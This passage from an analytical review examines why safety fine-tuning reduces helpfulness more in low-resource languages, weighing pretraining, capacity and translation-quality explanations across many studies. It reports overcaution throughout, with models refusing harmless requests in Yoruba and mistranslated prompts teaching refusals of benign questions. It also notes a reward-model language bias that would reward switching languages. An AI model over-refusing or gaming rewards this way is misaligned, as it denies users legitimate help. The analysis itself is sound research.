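*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has since used this figure in a much broader argument. It reviewed 207 studies and concluded that a pretraining bottleneck makes later safety training structurally ineffective in low-resource languages. Its main evidence is that reward models in these languages reach only 49–50% accuracy.

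The size of the review doesn't make that number more reliable. Only 18 of the 207 studies evaluated low-resource languages in any meaningful way, and Lucas and colleagues cite two sources for the reward-model figure, Shen and colleagues and *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of reward models in 23 languages. *M-RewardBench* found average accuracies above chance, from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. Accuracy fell in languages with fewer resources, but the benchmark includes none of the five low-resource languages that Shen and colleagues tested. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes primarily from Shen and colleagues and needs replication. They also write that reward models stay at chance whatever their size, but Shen and colleagues trained only a 7B one.

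Lucas and colleagues say their explanation would be refuted if, for example, a reward model trained only on high-resource data did equally well in the low-resource tiers of M-RewardBench. But the benchmark contains none of the languages that Aziz and colleagues class as low-resource, so it can't test the explanation for Yoruba or Khmer.

Other tests suggest that the reward signal weakens as text becomes scarcer, but they don't show that it vanishes. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 reward models and model judges, defining low-resource languages by the same 0.1% Common Crawl cut-off as Aziz and colleagues. On safety, average accuracy was 18.4% lower in those languages than in English. Most of the models did no better than chance on the safety pairs overall, so the average is a poor guide to what a good reward model can do. The best model chose the safe answer 81.7% of the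 time, averaged over ten languages.

Son and colleagues also gave the evaluators both good and deliberately scrambled reading-comprehension tests in 122 languages. The fewer resources a language had, the closer the scores for good and scrambled tests tended to be. One evaluator gave a scrambled test 1 out of 5 in English but praised the same test in Amharic and gave it 5.

There is also evidence that reward models are biased by language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored identical content in 23 languages. The evaluators usually ranked the better answer first, often in more than 90% of pairs, but reward models gave the same content higher scores in languages with less web text. One reward model scored a bad answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. If all the answers to a prompt are in one language, a constant bonus for that language cancels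 out, because only differences between scores matter. If the model can switch languages, the bonus rewards switching, which Zhou and colleagues raise as a risk for RLHF. An answer in Hindi is less helpful to a user who writes in English, even though the model hasn't refused. The study did not train a model to test this, and its lower-resource languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, have far more text than Kamba.

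A weak reward signal needn't come from pretraining, either. *Relic* (2025) attributes it to the preference data, which for nearly all open reward models come from high-resource languages. That can't explain the weak signal Shen and colleagues found, because they trained their reward model on all ten languages. But their low-resource pairs were machine translations, and if translation blurred the difference between good and bad answers, a reward model would stay near chance however well it knew the language.

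### Does more pretraining text close the gap?

If weak pretraining causes the gap, giving a model more text in the languages concerned before safety fine-tuning should shrink it. Shen and colleagues tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 that had continued pretraining on additional multilingual text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages and 55.0% in high-resource ones, compared with 70.6% and 57.4% for ordinary Llama 2. Both rates were 2.4 points lower, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. The on-topic rate rose by 1.6 points in low-resource languages and 2.2 points in high-resource ones. Shen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that more low-resource text in pretraining helps.

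Their experiment could not have shown that, because ALMA's extra text was in the wrong languages. *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ALMA, lists German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English, but not Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Mongolian or Kamba. Shen and colleagues point out that ALMA also trained on Flores-200, a collection of translated sentences that covers many low-resource languages, but Xu and colleagues built ALMA to translate between English and the other five languages on their list.

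Both groups improved equally, as one would expect if neither had received special help. The improvement may also be noise. With 500 test prompts per language, roughly 700 of the low-resource answers would be on topic, and the difference between two harmful rates measured on that many answers would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, as large as the improvement itself. The result neither supports nor weakens the pretraining explanation.

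Lucas and colleagues instead compared standard American English with 50 other dialects of English, so that translation and script could not affect the outcome. They tested 20 safety classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless. Without special training, the classifiers were 82.8% accurate on standard American English and 67.1% accurate on average across the dialects. Supervised fine-tuning on dialect data raised accuracy to 97.4% and cut the gap to at most 0.2 points, though the classifiers still missed harmful text 5.6 to 6.4 points more often in six of the dialects.

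Lucas and colleagues take the remaining disparity as support for the bottleneck. The main result seems to me to count against it, since fine-tuning after pretraining removed nearly all of a 15.7-point gap. Fine-tuning may have worked because the models already knew English very well. If so, a milder version of the pretraining explanation survives, in which fine-tuning can close a gap only where pretraining has covered a closely related variety. Kamba has no such relative among the languages a model knows well. The classifiers also only label text, so the test doesn't measure how useful an assistant's answers are.

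### Weak refusal signals in four African languages

More recent work looks inside the models. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, published in August 2026, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three instruction-tuned models. For English, they averaged the activations that harmful prompts produced halfway through the model and subtracted the average for harmless prompts. The result, E, is the English refusal direction. They did the same in each African language to get a second direction, L, and calculated how much of E it contained:

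retained share = (L · E) / (E · E) × 100%

The dot stands for the dot product, which is large when two directions point the same way. A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in Hausa shift the activations as far along the English refusal direction as harmful prompts in English do. A share of zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative share means a slight shift the opposite way.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
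|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

These figures are for literal translations that native speakers had corrected. Prompts rewritten to suit local culture gave similar results. The retained share is below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations, all except Llama 3.1 in Swahili, and it is negative in six. The other two models have a negative share in Swahili, so the amount of Swahili on the web can't be the only factor.

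Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the meaning of the harmful prompts, but that this doesn't lead them to refuse. If so, the problem would lie in how safety training carries over from English, and weak pretraining would matter less. Aziz and colleagues similarly argue that models represent harmfulness in other low-resource languages but fail to act on it.

Oppong and colleagues offer only thin evidence of comprehension, however. They cite the close match between the directions for literal and culturally adapted prompts (a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 is identical). But they calculated both directions by subtracting the same harmless average, and the two kinds of prompt are close paraphrases, so the directions would probably match closely however little the model understood. They also describe a Swahili exchange in which Mistral supposedly understood a request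 to find a buyer for stolen goods and complied, but they note that the model failed to understand one version and had limited understanding of the other. Native speakers found models repeating themselves, copying the prompt and switching languages. Qwen2.5 mistook a Twi question for Wolof and answered in French. These look like failures of comprehension, which the pretraining explanation predicts.

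The low retained shares are also hard to interpret because Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different collections in different languages, using a corpus of translated sentences for Twi. The Twi direction therefore reflects differences between two collections as well as between harmful and harmless text, which may explain some of its mismatch with English. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, that Amharic tokens are badly fragmented, and that no open model of this size has had explicit safety training in African languages. Without such a model for comparison, we can't tell from the measurements whether the model barely knows a language or was never taught to refuse in it.

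### What these studies imply for helpfulness

None of these studies measured helpfulness on harmless requests in a low-resource language with and without safety fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues used only harmful prompts, and their on-topic rate counts a refusal as on topic. A model that refused every request in Hausa would be useless to Hausa speakers, but it would have a harmful rate of zero and an on-topic rate of 100%.

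Lucas and colleagues nevertheless use the irrelevant answers as evidence of over-refusal. They cite Shen and colleagues for the example of a model refusing to tell a Javanese student about the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66, but Shen and colleagues tested no such question. They found that GPT-4's answers were on topic for 79% of harmful prompts in Javanese. About a fifth of the answers were therefore irrelevant, but this doesn't measure how often GPT-4 refuses legitimate questions.

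Shen and colleagues tested general ability before and after fine-tuning only once, and the result counts against the idea that the loss is fixed before fine-tuning begins. They ran the base model and two fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of English questions scored from 1 to 10. Supervised fine-tuning of all the parameters lowered the first-turn score from 4.78 to 4.34. LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, raised it from 4.78 to 5.00. The two versions were about equally safe, with harmful rates of 70.0% and 70.6% in low-resource languages. The same pretrained model therefore lost or gained general ability in English depending on the fine-tuning method. It is unknown whether the method matters as much in Igbo, because MT-Bench was given only in English.

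Weak pretraining also doesn't easily explain the results in well-covered languages, since Yoon and colleagues found that Gemma-3's gap in helpfulness loss was almost as large in Vietnamese as in Thai. Scarce pretraining data may matter more in languages such as Hausa, but there it could either increase or reduce the loss. A model whose answers usually miss the point before safety fine-tuning has little helpfulness to lose, so its score may drop by only a few points even if it serves its users badly.

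A proper test would repeat the ALMA comparison with languages such as Hausa and Igbo. It would start from one base model and continue pretraining a copy of it on a large amount of text in those languages. Each version would then go through the same fine-tuning twice, with and without the safety examples, and native speakers would judge all four models' answers to harmless questions. If the loss of helpfulness in Hausa from the safety examples was smaller in the copy with more Hausa text, and closer to the loss in English, weak pretraining would be a cause of the loss. If the loss stayed the same while the answers improved overall, weak pretraining would explain only why the model was poor in Hausa to begin with.

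## The explanation from limited capacity and the curse of multilinguality

A language model uses the same parameters for all its languages. English and Swahili text both adjust these parameters during pretraining, but there is far more English text. According to the capacity explanation, the model's English becomes robust while its Swahili remains fragile, because both languages must share a limited capacity. Safety fine-tuning then changes the parameters again, which degrades the model's Swahili more than its English.

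If limited capacity is the cause, the gap in lost helpfulness between low-resource and high-resource languages should be larger in small models than in large ones, larger in models that cover many languages, and largest for the languages with the least pretraining text. Researchers have shown that languages interfere with one another in small models. The evidence that languages with little text are affected most is weaker, and almost none of it comes from safety fine-tuning.

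### Where the term comes from

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They pretrained models of the same size to fill in hidden words in sentences, using sets of 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Every set included the same seven languages, among them English, French, Swahili and Urdu. They tested the models on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

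Going from 7 languages to 15 improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text, because the model could reuse what it learned in one language for another. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues attributed the drop to capacity, since a model of fixed size has fewer parameters per language when it covers more languages.

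They then widened the model as they added languages, using internal vectors of 768 numbers for 7 languages, 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The 30-language model then matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged. They attributed this to its vocabulary, the fixed list of words and word pieces it can read and write, which they had kept at 150,000 entries. A model can therefore run short of capacity in its vocabulary as well as in the rest of the network.

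The result fits the capacity explanation only loosely. Swahili and Urdu were among the languages that improved most when the first languages were added. The experiment also added languages during pretraining, whereas safety fine-tuning adds a new behaviour to a model that has already learned its languages.

### How a safety update can damage helpfulness

Interference has a simple mathematical form. At each training step, the software computes a gradient, which has one number per parameter and shows how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let S be the gradient of the safety loss, H the gradient of the helpfulness loss in a particular language, and η the step size. One step on safety data then changes the helpfulness loss in that language by roughly

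change in helpfulness loss ≈ −η × (S · H)

The safety step also improves helpfulness in a language when the gradients are aligned (S · H is positive), but makes answers in that language worse when they conflict (S · H is negative).

Take an invented model with two parameters, a step size of 0.1 and a safety gradient of (2, 1).

| | Helpfulness gradient | Dot product | Change in helpfulness loss |
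|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | −0.3 |
| Language A | (−2, 1) | 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3 | +0.3 |

The same safety step that helps in English does an equal amount of harm in Language A. The capacity explanation is that low-resource languages more often resemble Language A because a crowded model has fewer parameters that fine-tuning can change without disturbing those languages.

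Applying the formula to the cost gap is an inference, because none of the studies discussed here computed the dot product for real safety data and harmless requests in, say, Hausa, though this would be possible. The closest study is *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), which treats lost general ability as interference from safety gradients. Its method uses data on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness to estimate which directions in parameter space matter for general ability, then removes those directions from each safety update. In the example, removing the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with Language A leaves (0.8, 1.6). A step along this gradient leaves Language A's helpfulness loss unchanged, but the safety loss falls by 0.32 instead of 0.5. The method can only protect abilities that its reference data represent, so English reference data might do little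 to protect helpfulness in Hausa.

*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies the same definition of conflict to pairs of languages. Its method resolves conflicts in one block of parameters at a time, because storing a full gradient for every language would take too much memory.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one very small step and treats the loss as linear, but real losses curve. If the helpfulness loss in English had an upward curvature of 20 in every direction, the step would add ½ × 0.1² × 20 × 5 = 0.5 to it, where 5 is the squared length of the safety gradient. The total change would be +0.2 instead of −0.3, so the step would reduce helpfulness in English even though the gradients were aligned.

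*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar et al., 2020) argues that conflicting gradients do little harm unless one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. A training step then improves the dominant task less than the gradients predict and harms the weaker task more.

Developers also rarely train on safety data alone. Suppose each step adds the safety gradient and Language A's helpfulness gradient with equal weight. The sum is (0, 2), and a step against it lowers both losses by 0.2, even though the two gradients conflict. If Language A's gradient has only a tenth of the safety gradient's weight, the sum is (1.8, 1.1) and Language A's helpfulness loss rises by 0.25. Its gradient needs at least 0.6 times the safety gradient's weight to keep that loss from rising.

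This points to a simpler reason why low-resource languages might lose more helpfulness. The fine-tuning data may have too few examples of good answers in these languages to offset the safety examples. If so, adding more good answers would help without making the model larger.

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with the model's performance. A negative dot product between gradients in Hausa would therefore be a reason to look for lost helpfulness, but not proof of it.

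### Which languages lose in a shared model

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, measured interference between languages in pretraining. They trained some small models on Wikipedia text in one language and others on the same language plus English. In one test, the models had to find the names of people, places and organisations in text.

| Language | Training sentences (millions) | Trained alone | Trained with English |
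|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.2 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Russian | 13.1 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Arabic | 8.7 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| Telugu | 0.3 | 82.1 | 76.2 |
| Swahili | 0.2 | 85.1 | 86.1 |

Telugu lost the most, which fits the capacity explanation, but Swahili had even less text and gained. Wang and colleagues then cut the French and Russian text to 100,000 sentences each. The model trained with English now did better than the one trained alone, by 1.5 points in French and 0.3 in Russian. They suggest that a model trained alone on a small corpus memorises it, and that adding a second language counteracts this. Sharing a model can therefore help a language with little text more than it hurts.

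They also found that, early in pretraining, the gradients for Arabic and English conflicted, as did those for French and English, while two batches of English text gave aligned gradients. Giving each language its own feedforward layers, one of the main components of the network, recovered most of the lost performance, raising the average score on the name-finding test from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the 86.9 of models trained on a single language. But the model became much worse at applying what it had learned in one language to another, and its average score on that task fell from 57.4 to 13.8. A developer who trains refusals only in English relies on this kind of transfer, so separating the languages might protect helpfulness in Hausa while leaving the model willing to answer harmful requests in that language.

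Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, provide the best evidence that languages with little data suffer most, but only in very small models. They trained models to translate between English and 15 other languages, and compared them with models trained on one language pair. They also varied the mix of languages in training, from the natural proportions, with about 250 Czech examples for every Turkish one, to a more even mix with about 3 to 1.

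The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. It lists the languages from most to least training data.

| Model | Czech | Estonian | Romanian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million parameters, one pair only | 19.6 | 17.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| 11 million, all languages, natural proportions | 16.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 4.9 |
| 11 million, all languages, most even sampling | 14.5 | 13.6 | 21.7 | 10.8 |
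| 176 million, one pair only | 23.1 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 5.9 |
| 176 million, all languages, natural proportions | 22.4 | 18.0 | 23.9 | 10.7 |

In the smallest model, trained on data in its natural proportions, Czech lost 15% of its score, Romanian 30%, Turkish 36% and Estonian 41%. Sampling the languages more evenly restored nearly all of the Romanian score and raised the Turkish score above that of the one-pair model, but lowered the Czech score. At 176 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the three languages with less data did better in the shared model than alone, and Czech lost only 0.7 points. Shaham and colleagues conclude that serious interference occurs mainly when a model is very small relative to its data. The number of languages and their similarity mattered much less than model size, the amount of data and each language's share of it.

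A newer experiment suggests that different languages lose out. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a model of 1.49 million parameters to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones. He varied the number of languages from 1 to 12 and scored the model by the share of possible corrections it made, minus the errors it introduced. Averaged over ten languages, the score peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of about 40%. When he held the total training data constant, the drop was about 52%.

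In this experiment, the languages that the model already handled well lost the most points. Dutch fell from 0.464 alone to 0.164 with eleven other languages, and English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. Turkish, which had the smallest dataset, scored 0.102 both alone and with all the others. Spanish and Italian, which had the fewest words to correct, did better with other languages than alone, but Rahbar left them out of the average because the model made more errors than corrections in both.

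The fixed-data control shows that the decline doesn't come from the growth in total data, but it doesn't isolate capacity, because each added language leaves fewer examples for the others. Rahbar also capped each run at 8,000 steps of 256 words, enough to go through the English data about 58 times but the data for all twelve languages only about seven times. Part of the decline may therefore come from less training on each language. Rahbar acknowledges that his design cannot separate reduced training from interference or a shortage of parameters.

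### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Aya, which Cohere's research lab fine-tuned to follow instructions in 101 languages, is often used as an example of the benefits of model size. For *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions with 1.2, 3.7 and 13 billion parameters. Average accuracy on four multilingual tests held out of training rose from 45.9% for the smallest to 73.9% for the largest. Üstün and colleagues suspect that even 13 billion parameters are far too few for so many languages.

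The smallest model did no better than chance. One of the four tests has three possible answers and the others have two, so guessing would score about 45.8% on average. A model can also be too small for these tasks even in a single language, and Üstün and colleagues did not train a comparison model on fewer languages. Their results show that size matters a great deal, but not how much of the improvement came from reduced interference. They also don't show how size affects the loss of helpfulness from safety fine-tuning, because the safety-tuned version, Aya Safe, came in only one size.

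Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, looked for signs of crowding inside models. They tested 20 monolingual and 4 multilingual models on English and Spanish words with several meanings, such as "lamb" (the animal or the meat). They measured how well each model's internal representations predicted people's ratings of how closely two uses of a word were related. After adjusting for model size, the multilingual models explained about 16 percentage points less of the variation in the ratings.

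The multilingual models also had representations that covered a narrower range of directions, split words into more tokens and, in Spanish, attended less to the words that settled the meaning. Together, these three factors accounted for the whole difference between the two groups of models. However, the analysis is correlational, and more attention to the relevant words was associated with worse performance, the opposite of what Trott and Rivière expected. The models were all of an older type that reads text in both directions, and English and Spanish are both high-resource languages. The finding about tokens may matter most for languages such as Amharic, because the tokenisers of several current models break its words into many fragments.

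A mathematical result counts against the idea that many languages cannot fit in one model. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions a model's internal representations need to hold L languages well. They mainly required that the relationships between concepts be the same in every language and that a word lie closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning.

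Bafna and colleagues proved that the minimum number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Their construction represents a word by joining a vector for its concept, which all languages share, to a short vector for its language. The number of clearly distinct language vectors grows exponentially with their number of dimensions, so about 30 extra dimensions are enough for the world's roughly 7,000 languages. The largest model that Conneau and colleagues trained had 1,024 dimensions. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the curse observed in practice comes from data and training conditions. In their small experiments, it appeared in some set-ups and weakened in favourable ones.

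The proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that ordinary training will find it. It also covers only the geometry of representations, not the number of parameters a model needs to store each language's grammar and vocabulary. Still, it undermines the strongest version of the capacity explanation, in which languages such as Hausa must perform worse simply because there is no room for them.

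### Evidence from fine-tuning

Most of these experiments concern pretraining or translation, but Soykan and Şahin (2024), in *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, studied the stage at which models learn to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each model on 67,000 examples divided among 1 to 52 languages. In BLOOM-7B, a multilingual model, average accuracy on five tests peaked at 13 or 14 languages and then declined, which they describe as the curse of multilinguality.

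The decline is very small. BLOOM-7B scored 56.66% after training on 14 languages chosen for geographical variety and 56.45% after training on all 52. Repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be noise. The total number of training examples was also fixed, so each language had about 1,300 examples in the 52-language run, compared with nearly 4,800 in the 14-language runs. The decline could therefore reflect less data per language as easily as limited capacity.

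Soykan and Şahin also found that, in the BLOOM models, accuracy in a language correlated with its share of the pretraining text about as strongly before instruction tuning (a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match) as after it (0.58 to 0.65). The ranking of languages changed little. This is some evidence against the idea that any new training objective harms low-resource languages most, though the tests were multiple-choice and they did not study refusals.

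Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data during fine-tuning than the 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe. The developers tried different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and measured how often each model gave unsafe answers and refused harmless requests. The larger models were better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones that resembled them, so they could be safe with fewer false refusals.

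This supports part of the capacity explanation, since a smaller model needs a higher proportion of safety data to reach the same level of safety. That leaves a smaller share for helpfulness data, which exposed Language A to harm in the worked example. But Meta did not break the size comparison down by language, and a small model may be worse at judging borderline requests in English as much as in Thai. Meta did report that safety training in English did not carry over readily to other languages, and that some languages needed more safety data of their own than others. A small model that has to be safe in many languages may therefore need a particularly large share of safety data, though Meta did not test this.

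The cost gaps that Yoon and colleagues measured also don't follow model size. Of the two smallest models, Gemma-3 had the largest positive gap and Qwen3 had the only negative one. The four models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of capacity. A cleaner test compares 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models after the same safety training in every language.

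## The explanation from translated and repetitive safety data

Developers usually translate their safety data from English, so a training set can have the same number of safety examples in every language but worse examples in the languages that machines translate badly. According to this explanation, low-resource languages lose more helpfulness because of what the model learns from the bad examples. If so, better safety data would reduce the loss of helpfulness without more pretraining text or a larger model.

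### How the examples go wrong

Translated safety data harms helpfulness most directly when a harmful prompt becomes harmless in translation but keeps its refusal. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, asked native speakers to rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Training on that prompt with its refusal would teach a model to refuse drivers who want to warm up their cars. In another, "roofie a drink" (slip a drug into it) had become "steal a drink", where a refusal is at least defensible. MultiJail is a test set, but translated training sets can contain the same errors.

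The refusal can also be badly written, and a model fine-tuned on garbled refusals in a language learns to write that language badly. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had a model translate harmless training data into Hindi for *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. A reviewer found so many leftover English words that the team rewrote the translation instructions. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety classifier, reports repeated tokens in more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output.

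Stock refusals are a problem in any language, but they probably do more harm in low-resource languages, where the model sees few other good answers. Cohere's Aya, for example, had about 112,000 training examples written by native speakers in 30 low-resource languages, or roughly 3,700 per language. About 20 more low-resource languages had none. Aya also had about 3.8 million machine-translated examples in low-resource languages. (Üstün and colleagues classify languages by the text and datasets that researchers have catalogued for them, not by Common Crawl share.)

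### How many bad examples might there be?

The safety-trained version of Aya used 1,360 harmful prompts per language. Suppose that translation into some language makes 10% of them harmless. The rate is hypothetical. The model then sees 136 examples that teach it to refuse harmless text, and none of these errors occur in English. Their effect depends on H, the number of harmless prompts in that language that come with a proper answer:

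share of harmless prompts paired with a refusal = 136 / (136 + H)

The share is 1.3% if H is 10,000 and 12% if H is 1,000. A model won't copy these proportions exactly, and the refusals would probably cluster around certain subjects, because a mistranslated prompt usually keeps part of its original topic. A request about cars, medicines or locks would be more likely to be refused than one about poetry.

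Measured translation error rates vary widely. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), reviewers agreed with about 97% of a sample of Google's translations of harmful questions. For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues employed native speakers to translate MultiJail and aimed for a pass rate above 97%, but Zhang and colleagues' raters scored 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in 66 more. Hawkins and colleagues found that NLLB, which Aya's developers also used, accurately translated 91% to 99% of a sample of model answers from six languages into English, but only 74% from Irish and Tagalog.

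| Translations checked | Share with errors | The same share of 1,360 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, harmful questions | about 3% | 41 |
| MultiJail, poor or unintelligible | 4.2% | 58 |
| MultiJail, any notable problem | 11.2% | 153 |
| NLLB, Irish or Tagalog into English | 26% | 354 |

The last column overstates the number of harmless prompts with refusals, since many faulty translations still describe something harmful. But the NLLB figures are for translation into English, and translation out of English may be worse. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested five Indian languages, notes that some types of harm survive translation almost intact while others are distorted or disappear. None of these checks covers Hausa, Khmer or Amharic, where errors are probably more common.

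Automatic checks are also weakest in those languages. HaloGuard's developers used a model to reject translations that had softened a harmful request. In a trial on Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations confirmed as accurate by manual review, so they switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues translated their test prompts back into English and compared the meanings, but they point out that this doesn't show whether the text sounds natural. Their averages imply that models refused about 27% of harmless prompts in Yoruba, against 6.5% in the other five low-resource languages. Either faulty test prompts or the models' handling of Yoruba could explain the difference.

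Some prompts in safety datasets are harmless even in English. Zhang and colleagues used a model to grade MultiJail's 315 prompts, and it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless. Native speakers picked out one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Such errors can teach a model to over-refuse, but they are the same in every language, so they can't by themselves explain why safety fine-tuning reduces helpfulness more in low-resource languages.

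### What Aya lost when it learned to refuse

In 2024, Üstün and colleagues published the most detailed account of translated safety data at this scale. Their safety-trained model, Aya Safe, is now old, but they reported its performance with and without the safety data.

They took 400 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 160 from each of six categories of XSafety. Google Translate versions of AdvBench already existed in 12 of Aya's languages, and XSafety was already available in nine. In an inspection of 10% of the XSafety translations, more than 99% passed, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. The team used NLLB to translate each collection into the languages it didn't cover. They considered NLLB's quality questionable in some languages, so they used its output for training but not for testing.

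An early version of Aya wrote the refusals. The team put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model to check whether the request was harmful and, if so, to explain that it does not engage in such requests. NLLB had translated this instruction into each language. Üstün and colleagues warn that a translator can choose the wrong sense of a word like "toxic", such as poisonous. They sampled one answer per prompt, dropped the roughly 3% that were very short, very long or repetitive, and paired the rest with the original prompts. They gave these pairs a weight of 3% in Aya's ordinary fine-tuning data.

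Some of the "refusals" were probably not refusals. On held-out test prompts, GPT-4 judged the early model's answers harmful 8% of the time in English, 14% in Zulu, 23% in Hindi and 28% in Scottish Gaelic, even with the instruction in place. If the model did as badly on the training prompts, more than a quarter of the Gaelic examples taught it to comply with harmful requests. The filters checked only length and repetition, so they would have missed most of these. Such errors weaken safety training rather than cause over-refusal, so bad data can also reduce the loss of helpfulness.

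The training still worked well. In English, Arabic and Hindi, human annotators judged 89% to 90% of Aya's answers to harmful prompts to be harmful, compared with 4% to 11% of Aya Safe's. Another evaluation, with GPT-4 as the judge, covered 11 languages and compared two weights for the safety data.

| Language | Harmful answers, Aya | Safety data at 0.5% | Safety data at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 4% | 1% |
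| Hindi | 82% | 10% | 13% |
| Zulu | 65% | 26% | 3% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| Average of 11 languages | 82% | 11% | 5% |

English needed only the lower weight of safety data, while Zulu and Gaelic needed the higher one. A developer who uses one weight for all languages must therefore either leave Zulu speakers less protected or give English more safety data than it needs. Üstün and colleagues warn that the higher weight may reduce general performance in every language. In that case, making Zulu safe would also make the model less helpful in English, which would narrow the gap in lost helpfulness between the two languages.

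Performance fell on all eight general tests.

| Test | Aya | Aya Safe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 29.1 | 28.9 | 0.2 |
| Translation from English | 19.0 | 17.6 | 1.4 |
| Summarisation | 22.0 | 20.9 | 1.1 |
| Question answering | 77.8 | 76.0 | 1.8 |
| Choosing a cause or effect | 76.8 | 74.8 | 2.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.3 | 56.9 | 1.4 |
| Choosing the ending of a story | 90.0 | 86.8 | 3.2 |
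| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7 | 67.5 | 3.2 |

The two translation scores fit the explanation from bad data best. Aya's score fell by less than 1% on translation into English, which requires reading other languages, and by about 7% on translation from English, which requires writing them. Training on stilted refusals in many languages could produce this pattern. But the scores are averages over all the languages tested, so the loss could have come mainly from well-resourced ones. The appendices list scores by language for several versions of Aya, but not for Aya Safe.

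The paper does give one before-and-after comparison by language, for detecting toxic comments. The score is the percent chance that the model rates a toxic comment as more toxic than a harmless one, so random guessing scores 50. With instructions in the language of the comment, Aya Safe lost 5.2 points in English, 6.4 in Russian and 1.7 in Turkish. The average loss in the six languages other than English was 4.4 points, slightly less than in English. All seven languages are high-resource, so the comparison can't show what happened in Zulu or Hausa.

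Üstün and colleagues also compared the two models' answers to ordinary open-ended requests. Human judges preferred Aya in 36% of cases, preferred Aya Safe in 28%, and called the other 36% ties. GPT-4 preferred Aya in 50% and Aya Safe in 38%. If a tie counts as half a win, as in Yoon and colleagues' work, Aya, the model without safety data, has a win rate of 54% with the human judges and 56% with GPT-4, where 50% would mean no loss. The team looked for false refusals in English and Turkish and found only one arguable case, a refusal to give harmless financial advice.

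The team suspects that the refusals caused the benchmark losses because they were repetitive and narrow in subject. Human annotators had called them very apologetic and unspecific. The team didn't train a version with more varied refusals, so this remains a guess. The safety data also made up 3% of the training mixture, displacing other material, which could account for part of the loss.

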